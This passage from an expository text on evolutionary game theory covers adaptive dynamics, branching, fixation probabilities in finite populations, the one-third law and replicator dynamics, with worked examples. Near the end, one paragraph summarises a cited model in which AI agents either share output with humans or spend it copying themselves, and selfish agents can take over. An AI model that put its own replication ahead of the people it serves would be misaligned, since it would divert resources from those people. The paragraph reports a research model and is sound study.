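D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x) = (4b2 − 2c2)x + b1 − c1.

On the plot, a singular strategy x* is the point where a second boundary line crosses the diagonal. Solving D(x*) = 0 gives

x* = (c1 − b1) / (4b2 − 2c2),

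which is 0.6 in both games. If costs and benefits are straight lines (b2 = c2 = 0), D is the constant b1 − c1, and there is no singular strategy. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) reports the same for linear games played in groups whose members interact only with neighbours: investment goes to its maximum or its minimum, depending on the ratio of benefit to cost.

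A population does not generally evolve towards the trait that would serve it best. In game 1 everyone would earn most, about 4.42 each, if all invested 0.94, but at 0.6 they earn 3.84. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg, 2013) shows the same thing with migratory birds. Birds that arrive early win more territories but raise fewer young in the cold. If a bird's competitive ability falls by a fraction a for each day it delays, and breeding success follows a bell curve of width w around the best date, the singular arrival date is aw² days before the best date. With a = 0.05 and w = 10 that is five days, which makes the population about 12 per cent smaller than it could be.

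### Two kinds of stability

A singular strategy is evolutionarily stable if no nearby mutant can invade it. The curve of s_x*(y) against y must then have a peak at x*, so its second derivative must be negative:

∂²s_x(y)/∂y² < 0 at x = y = x*.

This is the ESS from the first section, restricted to mutants similar to the resident. On the plot, invasion fitness in the column through x* is negative just above and just below the diagonal.

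Convergence stability concerns residents near x*. A singular strategy is convergence stable if a population that starts near it evolves towards it by small steps. The selection gradient must be positive to the left of x* and negative to the right, so it must fall as x passes x*:

dD(x)/dx < 0 at x = x*.

In the snowdrift game, the first condition is 2(b2 − c2) < 0 and the second is 4b2 − 2c2 < 0. All four combinations of these conditions holding or failing can occur. The games below all have a singular strategy at 0.6. Hauert simulated the first three, and the same formulas give the fourth.

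| Game | b2 | b1 | c2 | c1 | slope of D | second derivative | at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 4.6 | −4 | −1 | attracts and resists invasion |
| 2 | −1.4 | 6 | −1.6 | 4.56 | −2.4 | 0.4 | attracts, but mutants invade |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3.4 | −1.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | repels, and mutants invade |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 | −1 | repels, but resists invasion |

In game 3, cooperation disappears if the population starts below 0.6 and rises to the maximum if it starts above. In game 4, a population that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there, but one that starts anywhere else moves away from that point. Osmond Lab's *Lecture 18* calls such a point a Garden of Eden.

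The two conditions are independent because the first varies only the mutant's investment, while the second also varies the residents'. A mutant that invests 0.01 more than everyone else raises the total in its own pair by 0.01, but if the whole population invests 0.01 more, the total in every pair rises by 0.02. Diminishing returns to joint investment therefore count twice as heavily in the second condition as in the first. In game 2 they are strong enough to bring the population back to 0.6 whenever it moves away, but too weak to lower the payoff of a single individual that deviates.

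Dieckmann (1996), in *Can adaptive dynamics invade?*, notes that a plot also shows whether the singular type can invade its neighbours when rare, and whether two types on opposite sides of it can invade each other. If k_y is the second derivative above and k_x is the one with respect to the resident's trait, the singular type can invade its neighbours when k_x is positive, and nearby types can coexist when k_x + k_y is positive. Since s_x(x) is always zero, the slope of D is (k_y − k_x)/2, so convergence stability means that k_x exceeds k_y. These conditions divide the (k_x, k_y) plane into eight regions, and Geritz and colleagues drew the plot for each. The singular type repels the population in four regions, attracts and holds it in three, and attracts and then splits it in one.

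### Evolutionary branching

Game 2 belongs to the last kind. Suppose that the residents invest 0.58 and a mutant invests 0.62. The mutant's invasion fitness is 0.0022. With the roles exchanged it is also 0.0022, so each can invade the other and they coexist. A third type now meets a mixture of two residents, and its invasion fitness is

(b2 − c2)(y − 0.58)(y − 0.62), with b2 − c2 = 0.2.

This is positive below 0.58 and above 0.62 and negative in between. A mutant that invests 0.64 can invade, and it drives out the type at 0.62, which now lies between 0.58 and 0.64. The same happens with later mutants on both sides, so the two types move apart. Geritz and colleagues call this process evolutionary branching and the singular strategy a branching point. They showed that near any singular strategy where two types coexist, a third type's invasion fitness is approximately ½k_y(y − x1)(y − x2), where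 x1 and x2 are the two residents.

Coexistence alone does not produce branching. In game 1, residents at 0.55 and 0.65 can also invade each other, but b2 − c2 is −0.5, so only mutants with traits between theirs can invade. The two types move closer together until only one is left.

For quadratic costs and benefits the formula holds at any distance from the singular strategy, so the branches in game 2 keep diverging until one invests the maximum and the other nothing. The population is then playing an ordinary two-strategy game. A full investor has an invasion fitness of 1.64 among non-investors, and a non-investor has an invasion fitness of 1.16 among full investors, so the share of full investors settles at 1.64/2.80, or about 59 per cent. Both types earn about 2.69, less than the 3.02 everyone earned at 0.6. Hauert and colleagues named this the tragedy of the commune, because evolution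 can favour very unequal contributions to a common good. With other cost and benefit curves the upper branch may stop below the maximum.

One general requirement for branching is that individuals affect one another through at least two environmental variables, such as two kinds of food. In the bacterial tank of the previous section, only the average nutrient concentration mattered, so two types could never coexist. Geritz and colleagues note that the plot is then antisymmetric about the diagonal, meaning that wherever y can invade x, x cannot invade y.

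The mutant's invasion fitness must also be nonlinear in its trait. In the hawk–dove game with mixed strategies, a mutant that plays Hawk with probability y among residents that play it with probability x has invasion fitness (y − x)(V − Cx)/2, where V is the value of the resource and C the cost of injury. This is linear in y, so its second derivative is zero, which is why showing that V/C is an ESS requires the tie-break. Brännström and colleagues treat such games as a degenerate case of adaptive dynamics.

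### How fast the trait changes

The plot shows the direction of evolution but not its speed. For that, theorists use the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, which Dieckmann and Law derived:

dx/dt = ½ μ σ² N D(x).

Here μ is the probability that a newborn is a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and N is the size of the resident population, which may depend on x. The trait's rate of change is half the product of the mutation probability, the mutational variance, the population size and the selection gradient.

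Each factor follows from how mutants appear and spread. If every individual gives birth at rate b, new mutants appear at rate μbN. A mutant whose trait differs from the resident's by a small step h has a growth-rate advantage of about D(x)h. If that is positive, its descendants escape early extinction with probability D(x)h/b, by the previous section's rule for a single mutant's family line. Their spread then changes the population's trait by h. Multiplying the rate at which mutants appear, the probability of escaping extinction and the step h gives μND(x)h², and averaging h² over all mutations gives σ². The factor ½ appears because only half of all mutations go in the favoured direction.

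Suppose 100,000 individuals play game 1, one newborn in 100,000 is a mutant, and mutational steps are typically 0.01. The population's distance from 0.6 then halves about every 3,500 units of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund's 1990 equation omits the coefficient in front of D(x), as does Hauert's. The coefficient is always positive, so for a single trait it changes how fast the population evolves but not where it ends up.

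### What the plot leaves out

A pairwise invasibility plot describes only mutants that meet a single resident type. After branching there are two resident types, and a trait evolution plot shows how they evolve. It has one resident's trait on each axis and arrows for the direction in which each trait evolves.

Geritz and colleagues illustrated this second stage with a model in which an organism's offspring scatter at random over three equally large patches and compete for space there. In each patch, survival before competition follows a bell curve of width w around the best trait for that patch, which is −d, 0 or d. The singular strategy is a generalist with trait 0, and it always attracts the population. It is also evolutionarily stable if its average squared distance from the three best values, 2d²/3, is less than w², which means d/w is below about 1.22. Above that value it is a branching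 point.

If d/w is between 1.22 and 2.10, the population ends up with two types, which share the middle patch. If d/w is larger, one of the two types, chosen at random, branches again, and the population ends up with three specialists. The pairwise plot has the same kind of branching point at 0 for d/w = 1.5 and d/w = 2.5, so that point can't be used to predict whether two types or three will evolve.

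A pairwise invasibility plot needs two axes for one trait and would need four for two. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, study strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that specify a probability of cooperating after every possible history of the last N rounds. Three rounds of memory require 64 probabilities. The gradient is then a list of 64 slopes, and there is still an equation for the direction of change. But convergence stability no longer has a single meaning when several traits evolve together, because the outcome can depend on which of them mutates more often or in larger steps. Ito and Doebeli (2019) point to models in which two social traits that evolve together reach outcomes that an analysis of either one alone does not predict.

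The plot also shows the sign of invasion fitness for large mutations, but a plus then no longer guarantees that the mutant replaces the resident, as in the competition model of the previous section. To check whether the two types would coexist instead, a researcher reflects the plot across its diagonal and lays the reflection over the original. Where two plus regions overlap, each type can invade the other.

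In some models, large mutations do not stop a population from converging on the singular strategy. The Osmond Lab lecture gives an example in which residents send a fraction x of their offspring to other sites, and a fraction c of those offspring die on the way. A mutant can invade if the fraction it sends lies between x and 1 − cx. With c = 0.5, the singular strategy is 2/3. Mutants as high as 0.9 can invade residents at 0.2, but mutants below 0.55 cannot then invade residents at 0.9. Each overshoot is at most half as large as the last, so the population still converges on 2/3. In the three-patch model, by contrast, when d/w is between 1.93 and 2.10, three specialists would form a stable community, but small mutations cannot produce it from one or two types.

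### Objections and replies

In a 2005 review, Waxman and Gavrilets concluded that adaptive dynamics offers useful approximations that hold only under certain restrictions. Most of the criticism has focused on the requirements that mutations be rare and small and that individuals reproduce asexually.

The theory assumes that mutations are rare enough for each invasion to finish before the next mutant appears, but real populations carry many variants at once. Geritz and colleagues addressed this with simulations in which new mutants often arrived before the population had settled and before the losing variants had died out. The populations still evolved and branched as predicted, and changing the mutation rate or the size of the mutational steps made no qualitative difference. This is good evidence for models like theirs, but not a general proof. Kisdi (2020), in *TPB and the invasion of adaptive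 dynamics*, also describes the results as robust to the frequency of mutations, citing Meszéna and colleagues (2005).

The canonical equation is exact only in the limit of infinitely small mutational steps, and in that limit branching never happens. Two types can coexist only if both lie within a distance of the singular strategy proportional to the step size. As the steps shrink, that neighbourhood shrinks to a point, which the population approaches but never reaches. Geritz and colleagues therefore assumed small but finite steps. A researcher can use the canonical equation to follow a population towards a branching point, but must model individual mutations to describe the split.

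Sexual reproduction is the most serious difficulty, especially for the claim that branching explains how one species becomes two. Geritz and colleagues partly addressed this by plotting versions of a gene on the axes instead of visible traits. Suppose an individual carries two copies of the gene, and its trait lies between the values the two copies would each produce alone. While a new version is rare, nearly every carrier has one new copy and one old one, so the new version's invasion fitness is the growth rate of these mixed individuals. The plot and its classification then work as before, and the gene can branch.

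But random mating between the branches keeps producing intermediate offspring. Branching makes these offspring less fit, which favours individuals that choose mates like themselves. Dieckmann reported a many-gene model, developed with Doebeli, in which such mate choice could evolve and the population could split at the predicted trait. Gavrilets and other critics doubt that mate choice in nature is often strict enough, or has a small enough fitness penalty, for this to happen. Brännström and colleagues take no side, but argue that even if populations first diverge in separate places, adaptive dynamics can help show whether ecological conditions allow both to persist once they meet again.

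## Finite populations with rare mutations

In a population of ten, or even a few hundred, an unfavourable mutant can take over by luck, as it can in the small patches described earlier. The sign of the invasion fitness no longer determines whether a mutant takes over, so we have to calculate the probability that it does.

In a finite population without new mutations, two strategies also cannot coexist forever, because chance eventually removes one of them. The remaining question is how often the mutant survives.

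### The fixation probability

Let a population of N individuals contain j mutants, and let at most one individual change strategy at each step. The number of mutants rises to j + 1 at the next step with probability T⁺_j and falls to j − 1 with probability T⁻_j. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) calculate the fixation probability from these transition probabilities alone.

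Let φ_j be the probability that j mutants eventually take over. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. For any other j, the number of mutants next rises, falls or stays the same, so

φ_j = T⁺_j φ_{j+1} + T⁻_j φ_{j−1} + (1 − T⁺_j − T⁻_j) φ_j.

Rearranging gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1}), where γ_j = T⁻_j / T⁺_j.

The ratio γ_j tells how many times likelier the mutants are to lose a member than to gain one. The first difference, φ_1 − φ_0, is the fixation probability of a single mutant, written ρ. The second is γ_1ρ, the third is γ_1γ_2ρ, and so on. All N differences must add up to φ_N − φ_0 = 1, and therefore

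ρ = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

If the mutant is neutral, every γ_j is 1 and ρ = 1/N. The same value follows without the formula, because the whole population will eventually descend from one of its present members, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Selection is usually said to favour fixation if ρ exceeds 1/N and to oppose it if ρ is smaller.

If the mutant has the same advantage at every frequency, the ratios all equal γ, and the formula simplifies to ρ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^N). In the example from the section on replacement, where the mutant has a 5 per cent advantage and a 4.8 per cent chance of success, γ = 1/1.05.

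### Imitation with mistakes

The formula needs a rule for how strategies spread. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used pairwise comparison, also called Fermi imitation after a function in statistical physics. Two individuals are drawn at random, and the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the second individual's payoff minus the first's. The selection intensity β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At β = 1, an individual copies someone who earns 1 more than it does with probability 0.73, and when β is very large it nearly always copies the better earner and almost never the worse one.

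When the pair consists of a mutant and a resident, the chance of drawing them in one order equals the chance of drawing them in the other, so it cancels from γ_j. What is left is

γ_j = exp(−β(f_M − f_R)),

where f_M and f_R are the average payoffs of mutants and residents. Earlier work mostly used the Moran process, in which an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Under weak selection the two processes give the same fixation probabilities. For stronger selection, Fermi imitation is easier to work with.

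In a small population it also matters that nobody plays against itself. With j mutants among N individuals,

f_M = [(j − 1)Π(M,M) + (N − j)Π(M,R)] / (N − 1)

f_R = [jΠ(R,M) + (N − j − 1)Π(R,R)] / (N − 1).

### Tit-for-tat among nine defectors

In the repeated donation game from the first section, with ten players and β = 1, the advantage of TFT is 0.2j − 1/3 when j players play TFT and the rest play ALLD.

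| TFT players (j) | Advantage of TFT | γ_j | γ_1⋯γ_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.133 | 1.143 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.936 | 1.069 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.766 | 0.819 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.627 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 0.420 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 1.067 | 0.344 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 1.267 | 0.282 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 1.467 | 0.231 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 3.97, so ρ = 1/4.97 = 0.201. A single TFT player takes over a population of ALLD players about one time in five, twice as often as a neutral mutant would, even though TFT cannot invade ALLD in an infinite population.

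The first two rows explain the discrepancy. A lone TFT player does worse than the defectors around it, but only by 0.133, so the next change in numbers adds a second TFT player 47 per cent of the time. Two TFT players earn enough from each other to do better than the defectors, and their lead grows with each additional TFT player. The invasion barrier of 1/18 is an obstacle to a vanishingly small fraction of a huge population, but a group of ten passes it if chance adds just one TFT player to the first.

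The same calculation for the other pairs gives these fixation probabilities:

| Mutant | among ALLD | among TFT | among ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | | 0.0005 | 0.736 |
| TFT | 0.201 | | 0.1 |
| ALLC | 0.000005 | 0.1 | |

Defectors earn 4/3 more than cooperators at every frequency. The difference would be 1 in an infinite population, but it is larger here because each defector meets one more cooperator than each cooperator does. Even so, a single defector fails to take over about a quarter of the time, because it may disappear before anyone copies it. TFT and ALLC are neutral towards each other, so a single mutant of either replaces the other with the neutral probability of 0.1.

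### The one-third law

Under weak selection, there is a simple rule for when a barrier is low enough for luck to overcome. If β is small, γ_j is approximately 1 − β(f_M − f_R), and expanding the formula for ρ shows that ρ exceeds 1/N if

(N − 1)·a_1 + (N − 2)·a_2 + … + 1·a_{N−1} > 0,

where a_j is the mutants' advantage when there are j of them. The early steps carry the most weight because γ_1 appears in all N − 1 products in the denominator, γ_2 in all but one, and so on. In a two-player game, a_j follows a straight line, so the weighted sum has the same sign as the advantage at the weighted average of j. That average is (N + 1)/3, or about a third of a large population.

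This gives the one-third law, which Martin Nowak and co-authors published in 2004. In a large population under weak selection, a mutant that the residents resist is still more likely to take over than a neutral one if its invasion barrier is below one third. In terms of payoffs, the condition is

2Π(M,R) + Π(M,M) > 2Π(R,R) + Π(R,M).

Traulsen and Hauert explain the weights intuitively by noting that, over the course of an invasion, a mutant meets other mutants in about a third of its interactions and residents in the rest. For TFT among defectors, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 0.3. If the game is shorter but the costs and benefits are the same, the barrier reaches one third when the continuation probability is 0.6, so TFT passes the test if the game lasts more than two and a half rounds on average.

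If the barrier lies between one third and two thirds, a single mutant of either strategy takes over less often than a neutral mutant would. Which strategy takes over more often depends on whether the barrier is below or above one half. Traulsen and Hauert show that, for Fermi imitation in large populations, this one-half comparison holds at any selection intensity, because the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is exp(βA), where A is the sum of the advantages a_1 to a_{N−1}. In the table above, A is 6, so TFT is about 400 times as likely to take over from ALLD as the reverse.

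The one-third law holds for several models of reproduction. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists the Moran process, several related processes and the Wright–Fisher process, in which a whole generation is replaced at once. For games among d players, *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) gives a version in which the payoff in a group with no other mutants has weight d, the payoff with one other mutant has weight d − 1, and so on down to 1. The law assumes a constant population size. In the simulations of growing populations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could help a mutant even when its barrier was a third or higher.

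Weak selection is the other essential condition. For TFT in a group of ten defectors, ρ is 0.1 at β = 0, peaks at about 0.23 near β = 2.7, and falls to 0.05 at β = 20. When β is high, players almost never copy a worse strategy, so the lone TFT player is rarely copied the one time it needs to be.

### A chain of uniform populations

Fixation probabilities describe what happens to one mutant. A population's long-run behavior depends on many successive invasions, which are much easier to analyze together if mutations are rare. The population is then nearly always uniform and occasionally jumps from one strategy to another, as in a trait substitution sequence.

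Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this picture becomes exact as the mutation rate goes to zero. If the mutation rate is proportional to a small number ε, the share of time in which two strategies are present is of order ε, and the share with three or more is smaller still. As ε goes to zero, the long-run behaviour becomes that of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state is a population in which everyone plays the same strategy. The probability of moving from "everyone plays R" to "everyone plays M" is the chance that an M mutant arises times the chance that it takes over.

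The proof uses only the moments when the population is uniform. Between one such moment and the next there is usually no mutation, sometimes one, and very rarely two or more. The probability of each move between uniform states is therefore proportional to ε, so shrinking ε slows all the moves equally and doesn't change the share of time the population spends in each state.

In the running example, suppose that a mutant is equally likely to play either of the two absent strategies. Write ρ_R(M) for the fixation probability of M among R, and D, T and C for ALLD, TFT and ALLC. The share of time at ALLD is then proportional to

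ρ_T(D)ρ_C(D) + ρ_C(T)ρ_T(D) + ρ_T(C)ρ_C(D).

Each product corresponds to one way for both other strategies to lead to ALLD: both directly, ALLC through TFT, or TFT through ALLC. These products sum to 0.074, and the corresponding sums are 0.168 for TFT and 0.020 for ALLC. Dividing each sum by their total gives long-run shares of 28 per cent for ALLD, 64 per cent for TFT and 8 per cent for ALLC.

```
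ALLD ──0.201──▶ TFT ──0.1──▶ ALLC ──0.736──▶ ALLD
```

The population mostly follows this cycle, which Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak described in 2005. On average, a TFT population withstands about 20 mutants before one succeeds, a population of defectors about 10, and a population of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) two or three. The population spends the most time at TFT because it reaches it easily and leaves it slowly. Without ALLC, it would play TFT more than 99 per cent of the time.

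The shares also depend on which mutations are common. Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate this with a game in which each of three strategies is a strict ESS. With ten players and equal mutation rates, the population spends 72, 6 and 22 per cent of its time at the first, second and third. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the shares become 10, 87 and 3 per cent. With 50 players the same change has little effect, and the third strategy keeps about 92 per cent. So in a small population, assuming equal mutation rates can determine which strategy is most common.

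### The effect of population size

Repeating the calculation for the running example at other population sizes N, still with β = 1, shows a pattern that cannot be seen from a single value of N.

| Population size | Fixation probability of TFT among ALLD | Neutral value | Time at ALLD | Time at TFT | Time at ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.333 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.1 | 28% | 64% | 8% |
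| 100 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Defectors do well in a group of three because the few points a defector takes from a TFT player are a large part of every player's payoff. They do well in a population of 10,000 because TFT must grow to more than 550 players, against selection, before it has an advantage. The chance of that falls exponentially with population size, while the chance that ALLC replaces TFT by drift falls only as 1/N, so in a large enough population TFT is lost far more often than it can return. The infinite-population conclusion that TFT cannot invade ALLD is therefore correct for 10,000 players but badly wrong for 100.

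Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, found the same for a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds: the population cooperates most of the time if it is neither too small nor too large. They also worked out how fixation probabilities change with population size N in every kind of two-strategy game. If one strategy is better at every frequency, its fixation probability levels off at a positive value as N grows, while the other's falls exponentially. If each strategy resists invasion by the other, both probabilities fall exponentially. Comparing these rates is often enough to tell which strategy a very large population will play, without calculating the probabilities.

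### How rare mutations must be

The chain is exact only as the mutation rate approaches zero, but for most games it is a good approximation when the rate is below 1/(N ln N). That is about 4 per cent with ten individuals and about one in 460 with 100. The rate must be this low because the next mutation should come after a neutral mutant's descendants have disappeared or taken over, which takes roughly N ln N steps on average.

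If two strategies can each invade the other, the condition is far stricter: the mutation rate must be below N^(−1/2)e^(−N), which is about one in 70,000 for ten individuals and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100. Selection pushes such a population back towards the mixture, so the time until one strategy is lost grows exponentially with N. No sizeable real population has mutations that rare, so the chain poorly predicts what an observer would see where strategies coexist.

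Traulsen and colleagues simulated 20 players in a snowdrift game, where cooperators and defectors coexist. At a selection intensity of 0.1, cooperators eventually took over in about 2 per cent of runs, whether they started as a quarter or three quarters of the population. The population moved to a mixture of the two strategies and stayed there long enough for its starting point to stop mattering before losing one of them.

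The running example has no such pair, so the milder bound applies. A mutation rate of one in a thousand would then be low enough for a population of 100, and a computer simulation can easily use a rate that low.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Because a mutant can take over even when selection opposes it at first, Nowak and co-authors proposed a stricter definition of stability for a population of size N. A strategy is an ESS_N if selection opposes the invasion of every mutant, meaning that a single mutant does worse than the residents, and also opposes its fixation, meaning that its fixation probability is below 1/N. By this definition ALLD is not stable in a population of 10 or 100, because a single TFT mutant does worse than the residents but has a fixation probability above 1/N.

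Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, showed that the two definitions can disagree however large the population is, even for mutants that differ only slightly from the residents. Many theorists had expected them to agree in large enough populations, at least for such mutants. The paper studies the continuous snowdrift game from the previous section, but with groups of n players instead of pairs. For any population size, Molina and Earn could construct benefit and cost functions for which a lone mutant earns less than the residents while two or more mutants earn more. In their example, with 200 individuals in groups of five, the singular investment is 0.257. Selection opposes every nearby mutant when it is rare, yet simulations confirmed that such mutants take over more often than 1 time in 200, the rate for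 a neutral mutant.

That result depends on choosing a game for each population size. Molina and Earn also fixed the game and let the population grow. In this case, the infinite-population analysis is safe if slightly different mutants earn less than the residents even when the mutants make up nearly the whole population. Selection then opposes their fixation in every sufficiently large population, under any rule for how strategies spread. If the mutants earn more than the residents at high frequencies, selection favours fixation under some rules and opposes it under others, no matter how large the population is.

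In game 1 of the previous section, where the singular investment of 0.6 attracts the population and resists invasion, a slightly different mutant with share p of the population has an advantage proportional to −1 − 6p. This is negative at every share, so the conclusion carries over to large finite populations. In game 4, by contrast, the singular investment repels the population but resists invasion, and the mutant's advantage is proportional to −1 + 4p, which is positive when p exceeds a quarter. Because this threshold is below a third, under Fermi imitation even the smallest mutations are more likely than neutral ones to take over the population.

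The two kinds of stability also differ in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026), which models AI agents that trade with one another and either share their output with humans or spend it on copying themselves. Agents that share, and refuse to trade with any agent that does not follow the same rule, are evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. They are not stable in a finite population with continuing mutation, because selfish agents can take over from a smaller starting share than these agents can. Agents that share, and enforce the rule only when they are a large enough majority, do better in the model and, at least in part, in simulations with language models.

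### Uses of the chain

The chain is popular because it reduces a game with many strategies to a list of pairwise calculations. In *Evolutionary Kuramoto dynamics* (Tripp, Fu and Pauls, 2022), the players are cells of the brain's internal clock, which benefit from being in step but incur a cost if they communicate. Each cell has one of 20 phases and either communicates or doesn't, which makes 40 strategies, yet the chain gives a single condition: in a large population, communicating strategies prevail if the benefit of full synchrony is more than twice the cost. Simulations of 20 cells over two billion steps agreed closely with this prediction. Researchers also use the chain to rank AI systems. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) treats each system as a strategy, measures how it performs against the others, and ranks the systems by the share of time the chain spends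 at each. Unlike a simple ladder, the method can handle cycles, so rock, paper and scissors each get a third. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), includes a ranking of 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. A version from 99.4 per cent of the way through came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 93.9 per cent came second, ahead of several later ones. When both players choose from the same strategies, α-Rank compares only what two systems earn against each other and ignores what each earns against copies of itself. This doesn't matter in chess, because one side's win is the other's loss. In the repeated donation game, it would put ALLD first, since a defector never earns less than its opponent.

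## What pairwise results determine when many strategies are present

Pairwise comparisons are enough for the chain of uniform populations, because a third strategy almost never appears while two are competing. When many strategies are present at once, each strategy's payoff depends on the whole mixture. In a matrix game, the values of the pairwise invasion fitnesses still fully determine the replicator dynamics, however many strategies there are. A diagram of arrows records only the signs of these fitnesses, which often don't determine the outcome.

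### Why the sizes are enough in a matrix game

Let a_ij be the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, and let x_j be the frequency of strategy j. Strategy i's expected payoff is then f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j. Subtracting a constant c from every entry in column k of the payoff matrix lowers every f_i by c·x_k, because each strategy meets strategy k a fraction x_k of the time and earns c less when it does. The population average φ falls by the same amount. The replicator equation depends only on the difference f_i − φ, so the subtraction doesn't change the dynamics.

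*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) applies the same argument to any rule that depends only on payoff differences, such as copying those who earn more. The economist Jörgen Weibull calls these changes local shifts because each one is specific to one opponent strategy, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains.

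The most useful shift subtracts from each column what that column's strategy earns against itself. The entries become λ_ij = a_ij − a_jj, which is the invasion fitness of strategy i among residents that play j. The replicator equation is then

dx_i/dt = x_i (Σ_j λ_ij x_j − Q), with Q = Σ_i Σ_j λ_ij x_i x_j.

Twelve strategies have 132 invasion fitnesses, two for each pair. Together with the starting mixture, these determine the share of every strategy at every later time. Conversely, two games with the same dynamics must have the same invasion fitnesses, because each λ_ij is a growth rate.

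Q measures a settled mixture's resistance to newcomers, since a new strategy n can invade only if Σ_j λ_nj x_j exceeds Q. It does not measure how well off the population is, because the shift discards the general level of payoffs. In the 1973 simulation of animal contests, Q rises from 0 to 22.1 when Hawk invades a population of Mice, but the average payoff falls.

### Competing strains of a pathogen

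Biologists sometimes arrive at the same equation without starting from a game. Madec and Gjini (2020), in *Predicting N-Strain Coexistence from Co-colonization Interactions*, modelled strains of a pathogen, such as a bacterium that lives in the nose and throat, to which hosts do not become immune. A host can carry no strain, one strain or two. All strains spread and clear equally fast, and they differ only in how carrying one strain changes a host's susceptibility to the next. For a host that carries strain i and meets strain j, the factor is

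K_ij = k + ε·α_ij,

where k is a common value, ε is small, and α_ij is the deviation for that pair.

With ten strains the model has 111 kinds of host. But because the strains are nearly alike, the total numbers of uncolonised, singly colonised and doubly colonised hosts settle quickly, and the strains' shares then change slowly. The theorem on similar traits relied on the same separation of time scales. Madec and Gjini showed that in the limit of small ε the shares follow the replicator equation above, multiplied by a constant that sets the speed. The 111 equations reduce to ten, with invasion fitnesses

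λ_ij = α_ji − α_jj + μ(α_ji − α_ij).

The difference α_ji − α_jj compares how open carriers of the resident j are to the newcomer i with how open they are to more of j. The last term compares how open carriers of each strain are to the other strain. Its weight μ is the ratio of singly to doubly colonised hosts, which equals 1/(k(R₀ − 1)), where R₀ is the number of hosts that one carrier would colonise if nobody else carried the pathogen. For R₀ = 2 and k = 1, half of all hosts are uncolonised, a quarter are colonised once and a quarter twice, so μ = 1. If carrying either of two strains makes a host more open to the other strain (α_ij = α_ji = 1) but not to more of the same strain, both invasion fitnesses are 1, and the two strains coexist in equal shares.

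Later work keeps this structure in more realistic models. In *Quasi-neutral Dynamics in a Coinfection System with N Strains* (2021), the strains also differ in other traits, and each invasion fitness becomes a weighted sum of the differences between the two strains. *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure* (2026) derives a replicator equation for hosts divided into groups. All these results require that the strains be similar and that the numerical values of the invasion fitnesses be known.

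### Rock, paper and scissors

Suppose that in rock–paper–scissors the payoff is w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each strategy earns 0 against itself, so a rare strategy's invasion fitness is its payoff against the resident strategy. Paper has an invasion fitness of w among Rock players, and Rock has −l among Paper players, so Paper replaces Rock. In the same way, Scissors replaces Paper, and Rock replaces Scissors. These results hold for all positive w and l.

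To see what happens when all three are present, follow the product of their shares, P = x₁x₂x₃. It is largest when each share is a third, and it is zero when any strategy is missing. Its growth rate is f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 3φ. Every column of the payoff matrix contains one win, one loss and one draw, so f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = w − l, while φ = (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). With a little algebra, the growth rate of P becomes

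½(w − l)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

The squares are never negative, so the sign of w − l determines whether P rises or falls. With wins of 2 and losses of 1, P keeps rising and the population spirals in to equal shares, provided all three strategies are present at the start. If wins are 1 and losses are 2, P keeps falling and the population spirals out towards the edge.

In the outward spiral, nearly everyone plays Rock for a while, then Paper, then Scissors, and the cycle repeats. During the Rock phase, Paper grows from a small share at rate w, and Scissors shrinks at rate l. The Paper phase then lasts until Scissors has recovered. If losses are twice as large as wins, Scissors takes twice as long to recover as it spent declining, so each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before. If the strategy due to take over next has a share of about 1 in 100 at the start of one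 phase, the corresponding shares in the following two phases are about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. In a population of a million, the last of these shares is less than one individual, so in practice a strategy would disappear and one of the remaining two would replace the other. If wins and losses differ from pair to pair, the same reasoning shows that the population approaches the edge when the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three wins.

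By symmetry, the chain of uniform populations spends a third of its time at each strategy in both games, so it cannot be used to distinguish the games either.

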